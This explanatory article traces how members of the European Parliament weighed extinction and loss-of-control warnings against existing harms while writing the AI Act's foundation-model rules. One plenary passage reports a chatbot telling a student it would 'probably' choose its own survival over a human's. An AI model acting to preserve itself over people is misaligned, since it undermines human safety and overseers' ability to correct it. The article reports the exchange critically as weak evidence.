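# Catastrophic risk in the European Parliament's debates on foundation models and the AI Act

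## How Parliament worked on the AI Act, and the warnings of 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few uses, sets conditions on others, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the great majority alone. The Act also puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which other people can adapt to many tasks, and extra duties on the makers of the most capable ones, called models "with systemic risk". The Commission's proposal did not include these duties on model makers.

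The European Parliament wrote its version of the law in the first half of 2023, when its members usually used the term "foundation models" for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. In March, an open letter (the pause letter) asked AI companies to stop training their strongest models for six months. At the end of May, the heads of three leading AI companies and many scientists signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI (the extinction statement). Members of Parliament discussed both warnings but disagreed about how a European law should respond to them. People still argue, on the basis of timing and wording, over whether the warnings influenced the Act and whether its systemic-risk rules concern catastrophe at all.

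### From proposal to law

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU must then adopt the same text. Voters elect the members of Parliament directly, while the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council under this "ordinary legislative procedure", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the Commission's proposal. Each institution first settles its own position, which the Council did on the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023.

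A parliamentary committee does the detailed work on a bill. One of its members, the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position and later negotiates on its behalf. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and bargain over compromises. The AI Act went first to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). An early edition of *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing for members, lists Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, as sole rapporteur. Parliament later gave the file jointly to IMCO and the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, became the second rapporteur. Committees on legal affairs, industry and culture worked on particular parts.

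Because two committees handled the file, each of the seven political groups had two people working on it. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a later edition of the same briefing, listed twelve shadow rapporteurs and two rapporteurs.

| Political group | Leaning | Members on the file |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | Brando Benifei (rapporteur), Petar Vitanov |
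| Renew | Liberal | Dragoș Tudorache (rapporteur), Svenja Hahn |
| Greens/EFA | Green | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National-conservative | Rob Rooken, Kosma Złotowski |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Far right | Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison |
| The Left | Left | Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná |

*Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on the parliamentary tracking site Parltrack, dates the committees' joint report to 22 May 2023. The plenary, where the whole Parliament meets, debated the report on 13 June and voted the next day, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote did not make the Act law. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that Tudorache immediately asked for the file to go back to the committees for negotiations with the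 other institutions, and that the plenary agreed.

Those negotiations, called trilogues, were closed meetings of small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's own history of the file, they took place in June, July, September, October and December 2023 and ended in a deal on 9 December. Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members therefore voted on two texts nine months apart. Only the second had a special tier for models with systemic risk, so speeches from June 2023 are about a text without one.

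### A law about uses, and a model without one

The Commission wrote its proposal as a product-safety law, like the EU's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, the maker declares what a product is for, checks it against the requirements and puts a CE mark on it. For AI, the purpose would also determine the level of risk. The Commission wanted to ban uses with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses covered AI in the safety parts of regulated products and in eight listed areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. They would need risk management, testing, good data and human oversight, with fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches. Chatbots and deepfakes would need little more than a label, and spam filters would face no requirements. The preamble stated the principle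 that AI may cause harm "depending on the circumstances regarding its specific application and use".

The product-safety method starts from a product's intended purpose, and the maker of a foundation model declares no particular one. The same model can draft a poem, grade an exam or rank job applicants, and the maker may never learn which of these a customer has in mind. *A law for foundation models*, an essay published in mid-2023 on the OECD's AI policy site, described the consequences. Without an intended purpose, the model falls outside the law. A fixed list of risky uses is too rigid for a technology that keeps acquiring new ones. The law also divides duties oddly between companies. If a small European firm adapts an American model to sort job applications, the firm has supplied the purpose, so it must answer for everything, including training data it has never seen, while the model's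 maker has no duties.

The essay argued for a particular reform, so its diagnosis should be checked against a source with other interests, such as the Council. In November 2021 Slovenia held the Council's Presidency, which rotates among member states every six months. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first partial redraft of the proposal, the Slovenian Presidency added an article under which general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and selling or using one triggers none of the Act's requirements. The Slovenians' reading of the proposal matched the essay's later one, but they were content to write the gap into the law.

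France, which took over the Presidency in January 2022, took the opposite approach. In a draft that May, the Council of the EU (2022) defined a general purpose AI system as one whose provider intends it to "perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering and translation. The draft also included a new title of rules for these systems. The Future of Life Institute lobbied on the new articles, offering recommendations in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) well before it published the pause letter.

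The Council's final position was more cautious than the French draft might suggest. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and the Commission's adoption of an implementing act, a piece of secondary law that fills in details. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states wrote that they wanted to keep "the final say" on how the requirements would apply. The arrangement postponed that decision. National ambassadors agreed the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December.

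OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two dates, on 30 November. Until then, general-purpose AI had been a drafting problem for specialists. Now anyone with a browser could see one system do dozens of unrelated things, and the companies behind such systems began to announce new models almost weekly. The Council had already closed its text. Parliament's rapporteurs had presented a draft report in April 2022, but the committee vote was still months away, so members could add duties for foundation models to their own version, which they did in spring 2023. In a June 2023 briefing, Madiega told members that the rapid development of general-purpose AI had shaped the whole policy debate, from definitions to copyright to the auditing of language models. He covered the warnings in a single sentence, which mentioned risks comparable to nuclear weapons and calls for a pause. A few lines earlier, he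 described the opposite worry, that heavy duties on foundation models would drive investment out of Europe.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. The institute is a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of our civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction", although the last two questions come close to it.

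Their main demand was concrete. All AI labs should stop, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The pause should be public and verifiable, and if the labs would not agree to one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also had a list for lawmakers:

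- new regulators for AI, able to track very capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking, so that people can tell synthetic content from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The open letter did not define "more powerful", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the first day of coverage. Two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and stressed that they did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

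Besides Musk and Wozniak, the first 1,100 or so signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-model company Stability AI. The count on the Institute's page later reached 31,810. The letter drew immediate objections. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called a moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought it unworkable without government enforcement. The linguist Emily Bender had a particular grievance because the letter's first footnote cites a paper of hers on the dangers of large language models. She replied that the risks lay in the concentration of power in human hands and in damage to the information and natural environments, and had never been about AI being too powerful. Several members working on the AI Act answered the letter in April with one of their own.

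The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs, published the extinction statement on 30 May, two weeks before the plenary debate. In a single sentence, the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, law or institution, and did not say when or how extinction would come about. In an email to reporters, which Bova (2023) relayed in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hendrycks listed "numerous pathways", including the use of AI to make bioweapons. The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion".

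Much of the statement's influence came from its signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta signed. In the same release, Hendrycks called for action on the harms AI was already causing as well as those that more advanced systems might cause, a point the one-sentence statement omits.

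The letter named a remedy and a threshold, and covered propaganda, jobs and loss of control, while the statement named one danger and no remedy. They also came from different camps, with some overlap. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Kahn reported it, but executives of all three signed the statement two months later. A company could endorse the statement without changing anything it did. Even so, writers on the Act conflated the two. *A law for foundation models* lists the Center for AI Safety's text among open letters "arguing for a moratorium", which it never asked for. A member of Parliament who mentions "the experts' warning" could mean either document, so the reference is worth checking.

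### What the records contain

Speeches in plenary are the best-documented part of the debate. Parliament publishes a verbatim report of every sitting, but the European Parliament's *Debates and Video* page offers the speeches only in the original language. Parliament used to translate the reports into all official languages. It stopped after a rule change in November 2012, set out in the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 181 and 182* (2012), and now translates extracts only when a member asks. The video, with interpretation, stays on Parliament's website for the current parliamentary term and the next one. English readers of a speech in Italian or Romanian therefore depend on a translation or the live interpretation.

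Committee meetings leave less of a written record. Committees normally meet in public (European Parliament, 2014), though they can close individual items, and Parliament films the open sessions. The July 2022 version of Rule 217 requires only minutes, which the committee itself approves (European Parliament, 2022). Minutes can be sparse even for the plenary. Those of 14 June 2023 record that Benifei and Tudorache spoke before the vote, but not what they said. Transcripts of committee meetings seem to be possible but optional, judging by an unofficial copy of the rules (European Parliament, 2025), where one clause begins "Where a verbatim report is drawn up". For most of what members told each other in IMCO and LIBE, the sources are the video, press reports and the members' own publications.

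There is no public record of who argued what in the trilogues, so outsiders rely on journalists and leaked drafts. The civil-liberties group Statewatch put the Slovenian draft, Council of the EU (2021), online although it is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation. The law firm Schoenherr posted *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a working text from after the deal, time-stamped "21-01-2024 at 17h11". Readers can use such drafts to date a change of wording, but can rarely tell from them who wanted it or why. The three institutions' starting positions are public, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets them side by side. The "compromise" text in its fourth column was generated by an AI tool, not written by negotiators.

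Official summaries also need checking. One line in the European Parliament's history of the file dates the final vote to March 2023, a year early. Madiega dates the Council's position to December 2021 on the first page and, correctly, to December 2022 further on.

### Chronology, April 2021 to August 2024

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **29 November 2021:** The Slovenian Presidency of the Council circulates a draft that exempts general-purpose AI systems from the requirements.
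- **April 2022:** Benifei and Tudorache present their draft report in Parliament.
- **May 2022:** The French Presidency circulates draft rules for general-purpose AI systems.
- **18 November 2022:** National ambassadors agree the Council's text.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **6 December 2022:** Ministers adopt the Council's position.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter. Press coverage follows on 29 March.
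- **April 2023:** Members working on the Act publish a reply to the letter.
- **22 May 2023:** Date of the joint IMCO-LIBE report.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **13 June 2023:** Parliament debates the Act in plenary.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its negotiating position. Trilogues begin the same month.
- **9 December 2023:** Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement.
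- **13 March 2024:** Parliament adopts the Act.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council gives its final approval.
- **13 June 2024:** Parliament and the Council sign the Act.
- **12 July 2024:** The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.

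## The case for rules on the models themselves

Some members of Parliament took the warnings of 2023 as a reason to put legal duties on the companies that make powerful models, regardless of how customers later use the models. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, so the rough outline below draws on a committee hearing, an open letter and some very short plenary speeches.

A law about uses applies only once somebody chooses a use for a model. The signatories of the pause letter feared that developers would lose control of the systems they were building, which could happen earlier and would not fall under any list of risky uses. *A law for foundation models* adds that the newest models may surprise people because they combine fields and can reach solutions that people "would never have dared to do". Only the company that trains a model has the data, the design records and the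 means to change it, so it is best placed to look for dangerous behaviour while there is still time to correct it. Lawmakers can accept all this without thinking extinction likely. They already require aircraft makers to prove that a new type is safe before it carries passengers, and they would insist on this more strongly if many aircraft engineers were worried about the type.

The case for rules on the models depends largely on how worried the engineers are and on whether anyone can write a duty for model makers that would reduce the danger. In 2023 one member gave a roughly correct figure for the engineers' fears. Members said much less about how the duties would help.

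### The hearing of March 2022

Parliament heard the demand for duties on model makers a year before the pause letter. On 21 March 2022 IMCO and LIBE, the committees in charge of the Act, held a joint public hearing. The minutes, European Parliament (2022), list Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, among the outside experts who took part. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later signed the extinction statement, spoke at the hearing. Both men had written popular books about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

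Tegmark and Russell both attacked the Slovenian exemption for general-purpose systems, which was then four months old. Tegmark's answer to whether the draft Act was future-proof was "clear: no", according to Science Business' *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs* (2022). He compared European firms that build products on American or Chinese models to Airbus buying an engine from a supplier that forbids it to look inside. If the engine failed and the plane crashed, Airbus alone would be liable. Russell said it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness "at the source", because the large vendor has the data and design information that many smaller European companies lack.

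Tegmark made the modest, concrete request that general-purpose systems comply with Article 15 of the proposal, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as Jones (2022) reported for the institute in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. The Commission had written Article 15 for high-risk systems, which must be accurate and robust enough for their intended purpose. It is therefore unclear how accurate a general-purpose system, which has no intended purpose, would have to be.

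Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that lobbies for responsible AI, told the committees that EU law already lets governments anticipate the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a technology. Chemical makers, she said, have responsibilities even when they cannot know what a buyer will do with the chemical. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* lists general-purpose AI among the exclusions she flagged, along with existing high-risk systems and AI in research. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, objected that the Commission had imagined one system with one type of risk and one user, and that reality would not be so linear. Tudorache seemed persuaded, and said the Act should be "truly horizontal", with "as few exclusions as possible".

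The experts were arguing about liability and testing. Neither Science Business nor Jones reports that Tegmark or Russell mentioned extinction, although both accounts are selective and one comes from Tegmark's own organisation. Tegmark described more immediate dangers. He quoted an experimental exchange in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 (an OpenAI model, though Science Business credits it to Google) advised a suicidal person to kill themselves. He thought the use of machine learning to manipulate what people learn from the media was perhaps the biggest threat to European democracy, and he wanted the ban on subliminal manipulation to protect society as well as individuals. Russell came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he told members that AI "may determine the course of human civilization", but he was praising the Act at the time.

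Jones also counts Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, among those who agreed with Russell. But Chander wanted the organisations that deploy high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before each use, which would put the burden on deployers rather than developers.

The institute had reached its position before the hearing. When the two committees passed their version of the Act in May 2023, Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, welcomed its coverage of general-purpose systems as consistent with a 2021 position paper. The pause letter therefore added a new and more alarming reason for a demand the institute had already made.

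Russell has since spoken to members much more bluntly. In 2026 he told a group of them in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", and that historians might record this as the biggest moral failure of government ever. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, reports his remarks in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The event seems to have been a conference, not a committee hearing, and it took place long after Parliament had finished with the AI Act.

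### The letter of 17 April 2023

The members who were writing Parliament's version of the Act answered the pause letter on Monday 17 April 2023 with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The reply is undated, and the date given here comes from Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Despite the title, Parliament had not voted on the reply, and only twelve members signed it.

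The twelve signatories came from an unusually broad range of political groups, with three from the EPP, three from the Greens, and two each from the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and the ECR. They were the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs, and Eva Maydell and Marcel Kolaja, who were responsible for the opinions of the industry and culture committees. Of the fourteen people the groups had assigned to the file in the lead committees, only the four from The Left and from Identity and Democracy did not sign. There is no record of whether anyone asked them to. One signatory, Axel Voss of the EPP, complained to the plenary two months later that fear had driven many of the proposals in the text.

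The twelve described the AI Act as a tool for "specific high-risk use-cases". They had become convinced that it needed to be complemented by preliminary rules for developing and deploying powerful general-purpose systems. The public's sudden access to such systems and their rapid improvement over the past year had made the members reconsider. They then turned to the pause letter, sharing "some of the concerns" in it but disagreeing with "some of its more alarmist statements", without identifying either. The Jerusalem Post reported the complaint about alarmism just after quoting the pause letter's line about machines that might replace people. The members plausibly had that line in mind, but this is a guess.

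The twelve did endorse what they called the pause letter's core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI required "significant political attention". But the letter's main demand was a halt to training, which the twelve mentioned without accepting or rejecting. They replaced it with a demand that almost any politician could support. Tudorache was more direct when he spoke for himself. In Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*, he called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the subject needed serious political attention.

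The signatories made one promise. Within the framework of the AI Act, they would provide rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", in order to steer the development of very powerful AI in a safe and trustworthy direction. The rest of the letter consisted of appeals to other people:

- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, and Joe Biden, then president of the United States, should convene a world summit to agree principles for the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI.
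- The leaders of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the EU and the United States coordinated policy, should draw up the summit's agenda at their next meeting, and should involve the European Parliament and the US Congress.
- Democratic countries should think about systems of oversight, and other countries, including non-democratic ones, should show restraint.
- Companies should be more open with regulators and should "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building".

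The appeal to companies comes closest to the fear of losing control, and the members made it only as a request. They kept their promise, since the text Parliament adopted in June included duties for makers of foundation models. A summit also took place, though the British government convened it, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

The letter is better evidence than any speech that members connected the warnings with rules for models. Ten of the people who negotiated the AI Act signed it, and they put the pause letter and the promise on the same page. But they never defined "very powerful" AI or explained how rules for foundation models would prevent the outcomes that the pause letter described. They promised a direction but left themselves free to decide what the duties would be.

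### Loss of control in the plenary debate

Benifei opened the debate of 13 June 2023 by contrasting existing risks with futuristic ones. Several members who spoke after him took the warnings about futuristic risks more literally. Their speeches, in German, Polish, Italian and Slovak, are in the verbatim report, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023).

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, made the fullest case for rules on the models. She said that half of all AI researchers had put the probability of AI leading to human extinction at 10 per cent in a 2022 survey, and asked who in the chamber would still board a plane with that chance of crashing. Aviation has safety rules for this reason, she argued, which let everyone use the technology safely, and Parliament was now doing the same for AI. Unlike other speakers, she added that regulating individual high-risk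 applications was not enough, and that the procedures that make large generative models such as ChatGPT safe to use mattered as well.

Geese's comparison with aviation supports her conclusion, since authorities approve an aircraft type before any airline decides where to fly it, and they regulate airlines and pilots separately. But a regulator who believed that a plane had a 10 per cent chance of crashing would ground it, so her figure, taken at face value, supports the pause letter better than it supports Parliament's text. Geese did not draw that conclusion. She spent the rest of her speech on disinformation, which people can now generate in bulk and which social media algorithms spread faster than good journalism. Without facts there is no democracy, she told members. She had begun with extinction, but she justified the rules for models with a harm of a very different size and kind.

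Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish member of the ECR group, relied on the pause letter for almost all of her speech. She repeated its warning about ever more powerful digital minds that not even their creators can fully control, and noted that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders had signed it. She ended with the letter's question about losing control of our civilisation, and answered that "we cannot risk" it. But when she explained how the Act would help, she named the prohibitions on social scoring, biometric identification and subliminal manipulation, and the duty to tell people when content is AI-generated. These rules govern uses of AI, and would not apply to a company training a system that its own engineers could not control.

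Francesca Donato, an Italian member who belonged to no political group, welcomed the rapporteurs' improvements but thought that the risk-based approach left some areas uncovered. She was particularly concerned about AI development running out of control, a worry that more than 1,000 experts and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, had raised when they asked for a moratorium. She did not suggest what the Act should add, but she hoped that other advanced countries would soon pass strict and effective laws of their own.

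Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member who also sat outside the groups, had programmed AI during his doctorate. He said the best illustration of its horror was the case of a student who asked Microsoft's chatbot whether it would choose its own survival or a human's, and got the answer "my survival". He probably meant an exchange that a German student, Marvin von Hagen, published in February 2023, in which the chatbot wrote that it would "probably" choose its own. The exchange is evidence of what a language model will write when a user provokes it, but only weak evidence of what it would do. Uhrík moved on quickly to who goes to prison when a self-driving car kills someone, and then to jobs, weapons and mass surveillance. He concluded that members should take the warnings of scientists around the world seriously and regulate sensibly. Alessandro Panza of Identity and Democracy, whose group had no signatures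 on the April letter, also cited Musk and Sam Altman and spoke of AI's enormous destructive potential, but in the same speech he worried about the EU's eagerness to regulate.

Tudorache had the most to say about the rules for models, because he had helped to write them. He told the chamber that generative AI "based on powerful foundation models" had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and that more and more of the digital giants were "fearing their own products". He used their fear to argue that Parliament should act now and not trust companies to regulate themselves. He also defended the rules on foundation models by arguing that the models had to be safe because millions of smaller companies and hundreds of millions of people might use them. Tegmark and Russell had made a similar argument to the committees in 2022. It holds whether or not anyone believes AI could cause extinction, because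 a fault in one widely used model becomes a fault in every product that depends on it.

Tudorache listed duties of diligence over the content that models generate and transparency about the copyrighted material used to train them. Two other signatories of the April letter, Deirdre Clune and Kim van Sparrentak, described the same part of the text in similar terms. Clune called transparency the "absolute minimum" and wanted developers to share how they had trained their models. Van Sparrentak wanted legal limits instead of self-regulation for large models such as ChatGPT, and binding environmental standards for them. Tudorache reported "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules, which is more plausible for duties like these than for rules that would have stopped a company from training a model. Of the members who repeated the warnings with approval, only Geese immediately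 went on to defend rules for models.

### The 10 per cent figure

Geese did not name her survey, but it was almost certainly the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, an American research group. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had already opened a New York Times essay with the same figure and the same aeroplane analogy.

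AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. It asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to spread their probabilities over five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent. Some 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero. AI Impacts also asked some of the respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 162 answers was 10 per cent.

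Geese was close, but her "half of all AI researchers" was about half of the one in six who replied, or half of a much smaller number if she meant the question about control. People who already worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Both questions also allowed for outcomes short of extinction.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in autumn 2023, published in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and got similar results. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading venues and were again about 15 per cent of those contacted. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median estimate was again 5 or 10 per cent.

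The worry was therefore not peculiar to the first sample, but it is less clear what the numbers measure. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Since a change of wording moved the answers by almost seventy years, a figure of 5 or 10 per cent for extinction is more an expression of unease than an estimate. Geese's argument needed only that unease, because if a large share of specialists cannot rule out disaster, lawmakers have a reason to ask model makers for evidence of safety. But her aeroplane comparison made 10 per cent sound like a known accident rate, which neither survey supports.

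### Von der Leyen's address of September 2023

The extinction statement had its most prominent moment in Parliament three months later, on 13 September, when von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. The president of the Commission gives this speech each year to take stock and announce plans. She first described AI's benefits for healthcare, productivity and the climate, then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats". She attributed the statement to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, and that the window to guide it responsibly was narrowing.

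She divided her response into guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act as it stood, and she thanked Parliament and the Council for their work on it and asked them to adopt it as soon as possible. Under governance, she wanted a worldwide body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN panel that assesses climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on it and advise on risks and benefits. The Italian news agency ANSA led its report with this proposal. To guide innovation, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models, and she wanted companies to commit to the Act's principles before it came into force.

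She did not mention foundation models, although Parliament and the Council were then negotiating duties for their makers, and she proposed no new duty herself. The panel fits the warning best. If specialists disagree as widely as the surveys suggest, and their answers shift with the wording, it is sensible to ask for a standing body to weigh the evidence, though it would not have bound any company. The supercomputers fit less well, because someone who believed the extinction statement would not start by helping more firms train models, even small European ones. In April the twelve members had asked her to convene a summit with Biden. She called for minimum global standards for "safe and ethical use of AI" but did not mention a summit.

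## The case for putting existing harms first

On 13 June 2023, three months before von der Leyen read the extinction statement to Parliament, Brando Benifei opened the debate on the AI Act by dismissing the same warning. Speaking in Italian, he said the whole world was watching amid a run of alarms about AI and about sentient algorithms wiping out the human race, often from Big Tech itself, which feared what it had created. Europe, he said, had meanwhile kept working on an answer to the risks that already exist, "not the futuristic ones".

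In the European Parliament's verbatim report, Benifei lists the measures in that answer. Organisations using high-risk AI would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights in the setting where they used it. People harmed by a system could demand an explanation, go to court and sue as a group. Employers would have to talk to the unions before bringing AI into the workplace. The list of banned practices would grow to cover predictive policing, the bulk collection of face images from the web, emotion recognition in some settings and biometric identification in public spaces. He also mentioned the new chapter on systems like ChatGPT, which he wanted for transparency and to reduce discrimination and illegal content.

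Benifei took the companies' fear as real, as Tudorache did, but he was less careful about what they had warned of. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement mentions sentient algorithms, and many signatories were university researchers with no product to sell.

### Benifei in April and in June

Eight weeks before his June speech, Benifei had signed the April letter on very powerful AI. He and the eleven other signatories warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and people's ability to steer it, "leaving the door open for more challenging future scenarios". Nothing in the speech suggested that he had signed such a warning.

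He was consistent on the content of the law. The twelve had already distanced themselves from alarmism, and the rules he presented in June were the ones they had promised. In his closing speech he urged members to stay ambitious on general-purpose AI in negotiations with the Council. But his stated reason for the rules changed from steering the development of very powerful AI in April to stopping discrimination and illegal content in June. Either purpose could justify the same chapter, so he never had to choose between them. The two purposes would lead to different laws only once somebody had to decide what model makers should test for.

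### Surveillance, work and borders

Other members thought Parliament's text did too little about the harms Benifei had put first. Kateřina Konečná and Cornelia Ernst, who followed the file for The Left, did not mention extinction in the debate.

Konečná, a Czech member, objected that the committees' text would not automatically treat AI as high-risk when it decides who is admitted to university, hired or dismissed. She could think of no case in which such a use would not be high-risk. She also wanted to ban employers from using AI to monitor staff without their consent, a practice she called a corporate dystopia. She and Ernst had tabled amendments on these points, and she said she could not support the text without them.

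Ernst, a German, argued that AI has no morals but the people who use it do, and that without strict rules it would become a plaything of the powerful. Her examples were all present-day systems that watch public spaces, predict who will commit a crime, or influence who gets welfare, schooling and work. She demanded a complete ban on facial recognition, including its use on recorded footage. She also refused to vote for any law that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders.

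Clare Daly, an Irish member of the same group, told the chamber "don't believe the hype". She was dismissing the promised benefits of AI, such as a four-day week or a solution to the climate crisis, not the extinction warnings. But her forecast, "more of the same, but faster and probably much worse", suggests she did not expect a wholly new kind of catastrophe. She expected governments to use AI for surveillance and control, as they had used earlier technologies, and was frightened by its use in courtrooms and in the war in Ukraine. She wanted lawmakers to be more cautious and to stop following industry, but she proposed no rule for models.

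Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had signed the April letter and was happier with the text. He said Parliament had chosen "Technologierealismus" (technological realism), a position between pessimism and optimism about technology. He defended the bans on mass surveillance and on software that claims to detect people's feelings or sexual orientation, and he stressed that the law would not touch most applications. His main demand was that the centre-right EPP respect the compromise its own negotiators had helped to write.

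The week before, the EPP had tabled amendments to let police use real-time biometric identification to find missing people, suspects in serious crimes and terrorists. It had lost a committee vote on this in May, but in exchange had won police the right to search footage afterwards with a judge's permission. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* therefore reported the debate mainly as a dispute between the EPP and most other groups over these cameras. The speeches fit that account, since more than twenty speakers raised biometric identification or police use of AI, while about ten mentioned the warnings or a pause. If talk of extinction was drawing members' attention away from surveillance, the effect was still small by June 2023.

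### The charge against the warnings

Rights groups and AI-ethics scholars went further than any of these members. They thought the warnings themselves did harm by drawing attention away from the companies and toward imagined machines.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major made this case in reply to the pause letter, which had cited their joint paper against their wishes. Their reply appeared on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, three days after the letter became public. They wrote that companies were already exploiting workers and taking data without permission to build their products, that synthetic media was spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and that power was becoming concentrated in very few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people believe a sentient being is behind the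 text on the screen, which leads them to trust the output too much and to blame the machine for what its builders did.

The four overstated one point when they said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda and wanted liability for harm caused by AI, but they offered nothing to the workers who filter violent output or the artists whose work had gone into the training data. Bender and her colleagues wanted such people to have a say in the rules, along with gig workers and migrants who face "digital border walls". Mitchell put the complaint more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

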